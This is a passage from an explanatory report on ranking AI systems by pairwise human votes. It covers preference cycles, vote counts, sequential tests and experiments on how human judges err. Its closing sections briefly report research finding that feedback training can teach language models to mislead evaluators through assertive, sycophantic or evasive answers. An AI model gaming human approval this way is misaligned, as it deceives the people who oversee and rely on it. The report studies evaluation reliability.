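Any system can come first if the evaluator picks the right baseline. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing more pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to them. This removes the dependence on one baseline, but the resulting ranking follows the Borda score. Huang and colleagues instead reword each prompt several times and discard the versions that produce many cycles. This makes it easier to rank the systems from the remaining votes, but if the cycles reflect real trade-offs between systems, it also discards evidence of those trade-offs.

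Published cycle rates are hard to compare because they depend on which triples are counted. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 as judges of long answers. These rates exclude triples in which the first two votes already rule out a cycle. A judge choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in half of those left after this exclusion.

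### Are cycles common enough to matter?

Cycles arguably matter little for ranking today's systems. They account for little of the variation in Arena votes, and designers produced no more of them than chance would. More capable AI judges also tend to produce fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles across 20 models. Without the six models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation is −0.60, and the rank correlation is no longer significant. Even researchers who design methods for cyclic preferences may have to construct cycles to test their methods. The test data in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) come from judging each pair of answers on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness.

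On the other hand, a small misfit can matter when two models are close. An error of two percentage points is harmless when one model wins 70% of the time, but Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over second place on Arena implied a win rate of just 51%. If the misfit in the older votes is typical, it is larger than that lead.

Cycles also become more likely when an evaluation combines conflicting criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for AI models. That count overstates how often cycles affect a ranking, because it included a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any three of six measures. Still, the result shows that trade-offs between quality and measures such as speed or length can easily prevent a single ranking.

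The evidence suggests that cycles seldom cast doubt on a clear winner, but they make the order of close competitors unreliable. The disagreement that causes many cycles is a bigger problem because it can put the wrong system first even when the majority prefers the better system in every pair. An evaluator should therefore check whether the leader also beats each serious rival in direct votes. If it does, cycles among lower-ranked systems don't affect that result.

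## How many comparisons a verdict needs

To check whether a leader beats a rival, an evaluator needs about 100 direct votes if the two systems are 100 points apart on Arena's scale, and about 9,500 if they are 10 points apart. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Stopping early and choosing the right pairs can save many votes, but the number still grows at this rate as the gap shrinks. This makes voting an impractical way to find rare failures.

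### One pair of systems

Suppose A's true win rate against B is $\tfrac12+\delta$ and $n$ people vote independently. If the systems are close, A's share of the votes has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when that share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true share must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. Hence

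$$\delta=\frac{1.96+0.84}{2\sqrt n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\left(\frac{1.40}{\delta}\right)^2\approx\frac{1.96}{\delta^2}.$$

| Gap in points | Win rate of the better system | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 19,300 |
| 1 | 50.1% | 950,000 |

The last two rows match Gemini 4 Carbon's leads over second place on Arena's text and software boards. Settling the one-point lead using only votes between the top two models would take nearly a third as many votes as the software board has for all its models. Arena also uses votes on other pairs, which helps to the extent that the Bradley–Terry model holds.

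These figures count only votes that name a winner. More than a third of Arena's votes don't, so getting 9,500 decisive votes takes about 14,800 in all. The formula also assumes that votes are independent. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a paper on surveys where people choose between randomly generated profiles, warns that assuming independence understates the uncertainty when each person answers several times. If every voter casts ten votes on a pair and any two votes by the same voter have a correlation of 0.05, the evaluator needs 45% more votes. Collecting more votes doesn't remove an error that most judges share.

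### Many pairs at once

Fifty systems make 1,225 pairs. If all fifty were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 61 false winners on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A system's share of the votes must then be at least 4.10 standard errors from one half instead of 1.96, which takes about 3.1 times as many votes. For gaps of 50 points, this requires about 1,200 votes per pair and 1.5 million in total.

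Some of the correction is unnecessary because the verdicts are logically linked. If A is no better than B and B is no better than C, then A can't be better than C. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses such links to rule out whole orderings of the systems. Its method certifies every comparison that a Bonferroni correction would certify from the same evidence, and sometimes more. It applies to benchmark scores rather than votes.

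Most of the comparisons are needed because there are many pairs of models, but few decisions depend on every pair. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, tested narrower questions on benchmarks with 15 models. Naming the top five took 36–38% fewer model runs than Khosravi and Huo's method, and deciding whether one particular model belonged to the top five took 46–68% fewer. Naming the top five takes a very large number of runs when fifth and sixth place are nearly tied, but the near-tie hardly affects the decision about a single model if that model is clearly above or below the cutoff.

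Researchers can also plan a study by simulating it. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026), which ranks 24 systems, defined power as the chance of recovering the right ranking. In its simulations, 80 participants with 30 trials each were enough for a 90% chance. The study recruited 106 people, who gave 3,180 valid judgments, or about 12 for each possible pair. Twelve judgments can't separate two close systems, so a plan like this depends on assuming realistic gaps between the systems.

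A system can even rank higher because it has too few votes. LMArena used to show only the best rank that a model's confidence interval allowed, and it acknowledges that this favoured models with very uncertain scores.

### Showing that A is no worse than B

A developer who wants to replace B with a cheaper model, A, may only need to show that A isn't much worse. Finding no significant difference doesn't show this, because with 100 votes an ordinary test misses a 50-point rating gap about 70% of the time. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 public claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that nobody making them had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as a match.

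The proper test starts with a margin $m$. The evaluator tries to reject the hypothesis that A's win rate is $\tfrac12-m$ or lower. The European Medicines Agency recommends the same approach for drug trials: set the margin in the protocol, justify it, and require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie on the right side of it. If A and B are in fact equal, an 80% chance of success takes about $1.96/m^2$ votes:

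| Margin in win rate | Votes needed if A and B are equal | Votes needed if A wins 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 785 | 1,230 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | No number is enough |

What counts is the distance between A's true win rate and the margin, so the cost rises steeply as A approaches it.

To call two systems equivalent, the evaluator has to pass this test in both directions. Singh calculates that certifying a compressed model on MMLU typically takes 2,164 questions for a margin of two percentage points and 8,656 for one point. Those figures are too low for the stated 80% power, because the formula gives each direction its own 80% chance of passing. If the models are equally accurate, both tests pass only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% at the two-point margin would take about 3,000 questions.

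*TextSeal* (2026) applies the two-way test to human preferences. Three people compared each pair of answers, one of which carried a hidden watermark. The researchers set a margin of five percentage points and ran the test separately for each language. Across all languages, the two kinds of answer won almost equally often, with a net win rate of 0.38%. A test for any difference in the pooled votes gave a p-value of 0.54, which on its own would not have established that the two kinds were equivalent.

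Small permitted losses also add up. If each of ten successive versions wins just over 48% of comparisons against the one before, every replacement is within a two-point margin, but under the Bradley–Terry model the tenth would win only about 31% against the original.

### Why stopping at a good moment misleads

All these numbers assume that the evaluator fixes $n$ in advance and tests once. Many people instead watch the votes come in and stop when the result looks convincing. Even when two systems are equal, the vote share fluctuates around one half. It has a 5% chance of being outside the test's limits at any one check, but a higher chance of being outside them at least once over several checks. An evaluator who stops the first time this happens reports a difference that would eventually have shrunk with more votes.

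In 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson calculated how much repeated testing of accumulating data raises the false-positive rate in medical trials. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, ten tests raise a 5% rate to nearly 20%. Using a 1.07% significance level for each test keeps the rate at 5%, provided the researchers plan the tests beforehand.

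Checking the results more often as data come in makes a false finding more likely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* reports simulations that ran a test every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, and found a nonexistent effect about 35% of the time. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times. Ordinary methods made at least one false statement about the ranking in 30–51% of runs. With no limit on the number of checks, the chance of a false finding approaches 100%, as *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes.

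Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, addressed the problem for experiments on websites, whose owners check results constantly. They defined p-values that remain valid no matter when the experimenter stops. Several groups have since built tests of this kind for comparing language models.

### A bet that can stop at any time

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and the University of Southern California, presents the most detailed of these tests for human votes. The test measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler.

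The gambler starts with one unit and bets on A before each vote. With a bet of strength 0.6, a vote for A multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2 and a vote for B multiplies it by 0.8. In general the factors are $2\nu$ and $2(1-\nu)$, where $\nu$ is the strength of the bet. If A is no better than B, the wealth can't grow on average, however the gambler varies the bets, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who always quit at 20 would end up with more than one unit on average. The evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every vote without raising the chance of error above one in 20.

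A second gambler bets on B. The test ends when either gambler's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of naming the wrong system. If that chance is 5%, the threshold is 20.

Suppose A's true win rate is 60%. A bet of strength 0.6 then grows by about 2% per vote and reaches 20 after about 150 votes. An ordinary test needs about 195 votes and misses the difference one time in five. Part of that advantage comes from a looser standard, because a threshold of 20 allows each gambler a 5% chance of winning when the systems are exactly equal. A threshold of 40 keeps the total at 5%, and reaching it takes about 185 votes. The evaluator also has to estimate the best bet from earlier votes, which adds a few more votes.

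The logarithm of the wealth grows by about $2\delta^2$ per vote on average when the gap is small, so the number of votes needed still scales with the inverse square of the gap. A running bet lets the evaluator stop sooner if the gap is large, without knowing its size in advance. An evaluator who plans a fixed sample for a 10-point gap collects 9,500 votes even if the gap turns out to be 100 points. With the best bet and a threshold of 40, the sequential test would need about 8,900 votes for a 10-point gap and only about 90 for a 100-point gap.

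#### Choosing prompts without changing the question

The number of votes needed to show that people prefer system A depends on the prompts. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common, and A wins 90% of votes on one and 60% on the other. A's overall win rate is 75%, but showing that people prefer A takes fewer votes on the first kind than on the second.

The test can draw prompts of the first kind more often if it corrects for this. After each vote, it multiplies the gambler's wealth by the intended share of that kind of prompt divided by the share the test actually draws. If both kinds have an intended share of 50% but the test draws the first kind 58% of the time, the factor is $0.50/0.58=0.86$ for votes on the first kind and $0.50/0.42=1.19$ for votes on the second. On average, this exactly offsets the uneven sampling, so the wealth still can't grow unless A is better on the intended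 mix.

For this example, 58% is the best possible tilt, and it reduces the expected number of votes from about 23 to 21. Larger differences between prompts would save more votes, but the evaluator also has to predict them. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to make these predictions from the prompts and some earlier results. A poor prediction wastes votes but doesn't make a wrong verdict more likely. In their experiments, this method needed fewer votes than choosing prompts at random in 57–59% of trials. Choosing the prompts whose outcome was hardest to predict needed fewer votes than random choice in only 12–38% of trials.

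#### From verdicts to a ranking

A standard sorting algorithm, such as merge sort or quicksort, can use the test to rank many systems. The algorithm selects a pair, the test determines the winner, and the algorithm uses that result to select the next pair. For 50 systems, merge sort tests at most 237 of the 1,225 possible pairs.

After a pilot of 20 votes, the method also allows more error on pairs that would take many votes to settle, especially if a mistake would barely change how well the ranking fits people's preferences.

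The researchers replayed votes on 46 models from a release of 140,000 LMArena votes, 19 from PPE, a set of 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes, and 17 from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model. They measured agreement, the average share of votes on a pair that favour the higher-ranked system. A random order scores 50%.

| Dataset | Agreement, quicksort | Votes used | Agreement, Bradley–Terry on all votes |
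|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 61.0% | 9.7% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 59.3% | 21.8% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.7% | 6.8% | 75.0% |

Merge sort used similar shares, so the method needed between about 7% and 22% of the recorded votes. A rough ranking therefore takes far fewer votes than were collected. The result is weaker evidence about close competitors, because agreement depends mostly on pairs in which one model wins by a wide margin. Swapping two of the 46 LMArena models that split their votes 51–49 would lower the agreement score by 0.002 percentage points.

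The percentages of votes used also depend on the size of the datasets. The LMArena release averages fewer than 120 votes per pair, enough to detect gaps of about 90 points. Certifying a finer order would take more votes than the whole release contains. Part of the reduction in votes comes from accepting more errors. Quicksort used 11.5–29.7% of the votes with a constant 5% error tolerance, and the version with a varying tolerance allows up to 99% on a single pair.

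#### What the error guarantee assumes

The test uses no link function, so its verdict on a single pair doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each prompt has a fixed probability of producing a vote for A, regardless of what happened earlier. This assumption would fail if voters' tastes drifted or a few people voted repeatedly. The evaluator must also set the intended mix of prompts in advance and give every prompt some chance of being selected.

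A guarantee for a whole ranking is harder to obtain, because the error tolerances for all the pairs the algorithm might request must add up to the permitted chance of error. A merge sort of 46 models can make 213 comparisons. At 5% each, the tolerances add up to more than 1,000%, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that ranking. Spreading a total of 5% over all 1,035 pairs would take roughly 3.3 times as many votes as allowing 5% for each pair.

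Even then, the theorem only guarantees the order that the same algorithm would produce if every comparison returned the true winner. If preferences run in cycles, that order depends on which pairs the algorithm compared. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found many cycles in both sets of Arena votes, although with so few votes per pair, chance alone would create some.

Runzhe Gu and colleagues avoid part of this problem with SERPANT, the method in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*. It also uses running bets on human votes and chooses pairs much as a tournament does, but it returns a partial order, which leaves systems unranked relative to each other if the votes can't yet separate them. This reflects the evidence more accurately when the leaders are close.

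### Which pairs to compare

Active ranking methods use earlier votes to choose which pair to compare next. One such method, from Reinhard Heckel and colleagues in 2019, tracks each system's win rate against the others and collects votes until the confidence intervals separate. In experiments by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, it used 52–73% of the votes and had the lowest agreement on every dataset. The method keeps collecting votes while two systems have nearly the same win rate, even if a direct comparison would easily separate them.

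The best choice of pairs depends on the claim. Suppose four systems of similar quality share 600 votes, and the evaluator fits a Bradley–Terry model to them:

| How the votes are spread | Standard error of the gap between A and D |
|---|---|
| 200 each on A–B, B–C and C–D | 43 points |
| 100 on each of the six pairs | 25 points |
| 600 on A–D | 14 points |

Direct votes are best for a verdict on A and D, but they give no information about B and C. The chain is worst because the errors of its three links add up. It needs three times as many votes to measure the gap between A and D as well as the even spread does.

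*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) generalises this to reward models and identifies two quantities that govern how much data is needed. The margin is the difference between the true scores of two answers. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs link all the answers. It is low if two candidate scoring rules could agree closely on every pair in the data and still differ widely on the answers that matter later.

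For a simple list of systems, connectivity equals the Fiedler value, a standard measure of how hard it is to split a network in two. With each link weighted by its share of the votes, the value is 0.20 for the chain above and 0.67 for the even spread. If no votes link two groups of systems, the value is zero, and the data don't determine how one group's scores compare with the other's.

Their main theorem bounds the share of pairs that a learned model puts in the right order. With high probability, for every $k>0$,

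$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ \Pr\big(|\Delta|\ge k\big)-\frac{D\,C}{k^2\lambda},$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin of a random test pair, $\lambda$ is the connectivity and $D$ is a constant. $C$ reflects the complexity of the model and shrinks as votes accumulate. The square reappears here, in $k^2$. But $C$ typically shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so halving the margin takes 16 times as many votes to keep the last term the same. That is much more pessimistic than the factor of four for a single pair.

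Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on answers from UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the first two datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But the evidence is thin, because HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly lower accuracy, and the datasets also differ in subject matter. In experiments with artificial data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low but not always good when it was high.

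Developers often face a trade-off between margins and connectivity. A common way to build training data is to generate $N$ answers and pair the best with a random one or the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger $N$ widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because middling answers are seldom compared with each other. They recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck.

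Sorting has a similar weakness. It compares few pairs of systems and infers the results for the rest. This gives the correct order if every verdict is right and preferences contain no cycles, but a poor estimate of how far apart the systems are.

### One disaster in 10,000 answers

Suppose A and B are equally good, except that A gives one disastrous answer in every 10,000. On the other 9,999 prompts, each system wins half the votes. On the remaining one, A always loses. A's win rate is therefore

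$$\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{10{,}000}=0.49995,$$

which is 0.00005 below one half, or about 0.035 points on Arena's scale. By the inverse-square rule, detecting the difference takes

$$n\approx\frac{1.96}{(0.00005)^2}\approx 800\text{ million votes},$$

about 85 times as many as Arena's text board has collected for all its models.

Checking A's answers directly takes far less work. If one answer in 10,000 is a disaster, the chance of seeing none in $n$ answers is $0.9999^n$, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 answers. An evaluator who recognises every disaster therefore needs to check about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and an evaluator who misses half of them needs about 60,000. If the evaluator finds none in 30,000 answers, they can say with 95% confidence that A's rate of recognisable disasters is below one in 10,000 on that mix of prompts.

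The votes are so inefficient because people have to choose between equally good answers on all the other prompts, and those random choices make the rare vote against a disastrous answer hard to detect. If voters always called equally good answers a tie, only the disastrous answers would produce decisive votes, and about 80,000 comparisons would be enough.

Both methods need less data when the evaluator knows which kind of prompt leads to disasters. If all the disasters occur in the 1% of prompts that ask about drug doses, an evaluator who tests only those prompts needs to check about 300 answers or collect about 78,000 votes.

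## Experiments with human judges

The vote counts in the previous section are based on the assumption that judges' errors are random and cancel out. Experiments with human judges suggest that comparing is often somewhat more accurate than scoring, but that some errors go in the same direction each time, so more votes don't remove them.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments with 100 workers each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker got one of two versions of a task at random. One version asked for numbers, such as the ages of ten people in photographs. The other showed the same items in pairs and asked which had the larger number.

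To put the two on the same footing, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, later revised some of the results:

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
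| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with one another.

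Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, but mostly by a few percentage points. The 2014 paper reported a 46% error for scoring city distances, and the revision to 20% removed its most striking result. The method also counts a tie between two scores as half an error, which penalises workers for rounding. Comparing was faster in every task, but the times are for whole tasks, and the two versions may not have asked for the same number of answers.

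For three tasks, Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five workers to estimate the true numbers. Comparisons gave a more accurate order than scores in all three. For city distances, the correlation with the true order (1 if perfect, 0 if random) was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.09 with scores. Comparisons also had half the squared error of scores in estimating the relative sizes of the distances, but they had no such advantage for spelling mistakes. This test favored comparisons because the researchers first rescaled every set of estimates to the same highest and lowest values, which comparisons alone can't supply.

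### How much noise is too much

The 2015 paper gives a criterion for choosing between the two methods. Suppose $d$ items have qualities between $-B$ and $B$. A score is an item's quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. In a comparison, the judge perceives the difference between two items' qualities plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports only which item seems better. The evaluator spreads $n$ judgments evenly over the items when scoring, or over the pairs when comparing.

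With scores, the average squared error per item is $\sigma_c^2d/n$. With comparisons, the best achievable error in the worst case lies between $b_\ell\,\sigma^2d/n$ and $b_u\,\sigma^2d/n$, where $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend only on $\sigma$ and $B$. The factor $d/n$ cancels, so:

- comparing is better if $b_u\,\sigma^2<\sigma_c^2$;
- scoring is better if $b_\ell\,\sigma^2>\sigma_c^2$.

The 2014 paper gives explicit values for both constants. They are $b_\ell=0.0008\kappa$ and $b_u=5/\kappa^2$, with

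$$\kappa=\Phi(2B/\sigma)\,\big(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. Take $B=1$ and $\sigma=2$, so that the best possible item beats the worst 84% of the time. Then $\kappa=0.84\times0.16\approx0.13$, and $b_u\approx280$. Comparing is guaranteed to be better only if the noise in scores, $\sigma_c$, exceeds 33. Scoring is guaranteed to be better only if $\sigma_c$ is below 0.02. Quality itself spans only 2 units, so nearly every realistic case falls between the two limits, where the criterion gives no answer. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't located the exact boundary. Their useful result is that the choice doesn't depend on the number of items or judgments.

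When there are many items of similar quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives a sharper boundary. The error per item from comparisons is then about $(\pi/4)\,\sigma^2d/n$, so comparing is better than scoring if $\sigma<1.13\,\sigma_c$. With $\sigma=2$, comparing is better if the scoring noise $\sigma_c$ is above 1.77.

If people compared two items by silently scoring each and picking the higher, the noise in the difference would be $1.41\,\sigma_c$, and scoring would be the better method. Comparing is therefore better only if people judge a difference more accurately than they could by subtracting one score from another. The Mechanical Turk results suggest that they often do. Shah and colleagues recommend checking this first with a small pilot, using questions whose answers are known.

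*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) also reports higher agreement from comparisons than from ratings. Five annotators judged the aesthetics of 612 pairs of images. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.37 when they compared the images and 0.31 when the researchers derived the comparisons from ratings.

### How often judges agree

Early figures for agreement between human judges of language model responses were low, given that two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators 63% of the time in HH-RLHF, a dataset the company released in 2022. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared one Mechanical Turk worker's choices on 500 pairs with the majority choice of three others and found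 62.7% agreement, with half credit when only one side called a tie.

More recent agreement figures depend heavily on whether judges can call a tie. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six annotators judge the same 120 pairs of answers, then dropped one who agreed less with the rest. The other five had an alpha of 0.47, on a scale similar to kappa's. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% agreement if judges pick each side equally often. So judges seem to disagree more about whether a difference matters than about which answer is better.

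#### The same person, three days later

Some disagreement between people arises because each person is inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but in so small a sample the difference could be due to chance.

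Suppose each person has a settled preference and each vote matches it with probability $p$, independently of their other votes. Two votes by the same person on the same pair agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Setting this to 0.68 gives $p=0.8$, so even a perfect model of what these people prefer would match only 80% of their votes. Random errors at this rate also shrink a system's lead from $\delta$ to $0.6\delta$, so by the inverse-square rule an evaluator needs about 2.8 times as many votes as with judges who make no such errors.

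Judges were more consistent in other repeat tests. Researchers who voted in *SciArena* (2025) judged some examples again after at least two weeks, and their preferences remained stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale when they later saw the same pairs in reverse order. But rating similarity may be easier than choosing the better answer. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate-level judges were often inconsistent when the answers were complex and good.

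The wording of the instructions also affects agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

#### Experts and crowds

Experts and crowds can disagree so much that the choice of judges matters more than their number. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd workers' median ratings of summaries with experts' ratings. Their agreement (alpha) on whether a summary was consistent with its source was −0.35, worse than chance. The AI model Gemma 3 reached 0.65 against the same experts. The crowd's ratings also didn't distinguish consistency from the other three qualities they were supposed to measure, such as coherence. More crowd workers would have given a more precise estimate of something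 the experts weren't measuring. Expert ratings also have problems. Both the crowd and the AI judges agreed with the experts on fluency less than chance would predict.

Experts also agree much more on some qualities than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies by AI systems. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem, and only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The low agreement on endorsement is worrying because that quality is the most closely related to flattery.

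Judges can have a high rate of agreement largely by chance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 comments from reviews of research papers were correct. They agreed on 85.8%, but because they called most comments correct, they would have agreed on about 80% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

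Bansal and colleagues also asked whether ratings and comparisons favour the same answers. Thirteen workers rated 1,000 answers from a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs. Four workers judged each answer or pair, and the researchers combined three of the four judgments.

The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. Given how often each method produced ties and wins, they would have agreed on 33% by chance. But the headline figure of about 60% inconsistency overstates the conflict, because in 45% of pairs one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. When both named a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

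Different people did the rating and the comparing, so part of the inconsistency is ordinary disagreement between people. A second group of comparers would also have contradicted the first on many pairs, but the study has no such group as a baseline. The workers' explanations still suggest that raters and comparers looked for different things. In one case, the comparers chose an answer because it was dense and found the other dull, while the raters marked the dense answer down for its density and for ignoring the instructions.

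The better evidence comes from a second experiment. The researchers trained two reward models on feedback from GPT-3.5, one on ratings and the other on comparisons. Each then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to 553 new prompts. People judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003:

| How people judged | Gain in win rate, model trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, model trained on comparisons |
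|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good as training on ratings if people compare the results, and no better if they rate them. A developer who trains and tests with the same method may therefore overestimate the improvement.

Direct scoring and pairwise comparison can agree much better when judges know what they are measuring. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores for one set of texts correlated at 0.85 with Bradley–Terry scores from human comparisons. The texts were social-science data rather than chatbot answers, and the two methods still disagreed considerably on some of them.

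### Errors that more votes make worse

A random error is as likely to help one answer as the other. A systematic error leans the same way each time, for example towards the answer with the more confident tone. The difference shows when an evaluator collects more votes. Suppose one answer is correct and the other wrong, and voters judge independently:

| Votes | Majority is right if 55% of voters favour the correct answer | Majority is right if 55% favour the wrong answer |
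|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, judges are only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, yet the majority of 1,001 votes is almost certain to be right. In the last column, the majority of the same number of votes is almost certain to be wrong. The confidence interval would be just as narrow, and the votes alone would not reveal the error.

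In practice, judges are likely to be misled on some prompts and not on others. Suppose they choose the better answer 80% of the time on seven prompts out of ten, but on the other three a hidden flaw makes them choose the worse answer 55% of the time. A single vote per prompt is right 69.5% of the time on average. With unlimited votes on each prompt, the majority is right on the first seven and wrong on the last three, so accuracy rises by only half a percentage point, to 70%.

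#### Asking judges for their reasons

Judges often can't say what influenced them. Wu describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by citing differences that didn't exist.

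Wu tested whether people who compare AI answers notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty participants each picked the better of two answers in repeated trials. In four trials per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

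The original votes may still have been careful, because the swap came afterwards, when participants could no longer see both answers. About 40% of participants showed some awareness that something had changed, though many of them still let most swaps pass. The result undermines the common practice of checking data quality by asking annotators for written reasons, because the justifications for swapped answers looked just like the genuine ones in length and writing time.

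### Length, confidence and flattery

A controlled test of a bias changes one feature of an item without changing its quality, as the experiment with identical stockings did. Most data on AI answers don't separate the two, so if people prefer longer answers, it may be because the extra text contains something useful.

The evidence on whether people prefer longer answers is mixed. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and higher-rated answers weren't longer either. But these were short answers from one small model, and the researchers warn against concluding that people never favour length.

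A reward model may favor long answers even if the judges whose votes trained it did not. Wu trained reward models on the HH-RLHF votes after randomly swapping a growing share of the labels. With half of them swapped, the labels contained no information about preference, so the model relied on length instead, and the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or wordy. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. After this training, weasel words were 9.8% more common and empty rhetoric 6.1% more common on a test of political neutrality. Satisfaction and evasiveness rose together, but that alone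 doesn't show that evaluators were rewarding the evasions.

Human judges don't always prefer answers that try to please them. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, each pair contained one answer that used the participant's personal details and one that didn't. When the AI model was instructed to personalise wherever possible, participants preferred the impersonal answer 49% of the time and the personal one 35%. AI judges chose the personalised answers much more often than the participants did. Replacing these participants with an AI judge would therefore have added a systematic error in favour of personalised answers.

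### Approval up, correctness flat

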